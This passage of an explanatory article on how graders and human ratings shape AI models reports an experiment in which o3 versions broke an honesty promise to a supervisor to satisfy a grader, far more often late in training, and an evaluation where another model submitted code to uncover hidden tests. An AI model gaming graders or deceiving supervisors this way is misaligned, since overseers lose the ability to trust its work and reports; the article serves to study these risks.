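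Researchers used versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved early and late in a long period of training, without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor.

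| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended much more on what the documents said about the grader. The pattern also held for purely stylistic choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions followed the grader's supposed preferences more closely, while their response to other authorities changed little.

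These were unfinished versions of one model, and the two sets of documents may have differed in ways the researchers did not intend. The experiment also used an automated grader, so it does not show that training on human ratings has the same effect. It does show that developers cannot assume a model that passes every check has learned what the checks were for. Hiding the tests is not always enough either. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation in which another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, submitted code designed to reveal information about hidden tests.

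### Findings that do not carry over

Style cues that help raters judge people may be useless for judging a model. A student who writes 400 words in 25 minutes has shown some fluency, and a freelancer who tailored a proposal before ChatGPT had at least read the job post. A model can produce either in seconds, whether or not it knows the subject. Raters who learned to trust these cues in people's work may keep trusting them in AI output, where they deserve less weight.

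The same is true of a confident tone. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 models to judge political statements that journalists had fact-checked. The assertiveness of the models' writing was only weakly related to their internal certainty, which researchers can estimate but users cannot see. When that certainty was low, the models' explanations still sounded too confident. Tone was a less reliable guide for these models than it is for eyewitnesses giving a first statement under proper questioning.

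Some of the difficulties in judging people disappear with AI. Employers cannot see how well rejected candidates would have done the job, but developers can test a rejected answer as easily as the one raters chose, and can ask a model the same question a thousand times. In mathematics and programming, they can therefore measure the validity of human ratings directly, without the assumptions that studies of interviews and student ratings need.

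Written answers also have no face, accent or handwriting. A famous developer's name could affect ratings the way a price affects ratings of wine, but Arena hides the names until people have voted. Developers can also remove bold text and emojis before showing an answer to raters. Length is harder to hide, because shortening an answer usually removes some of its content.

Effect sizes from human studies are of little use for predicting how training will change a model. The link between length and SAT essay scores, for instance, doesn't predict how long a model's answers will become, because that depends on the reward model and the amount of training. Results from one AI model may not apply to the next either. Wu and colleagues looked for studies of sycophancy and stock phrases in models available in October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of the newest ones.
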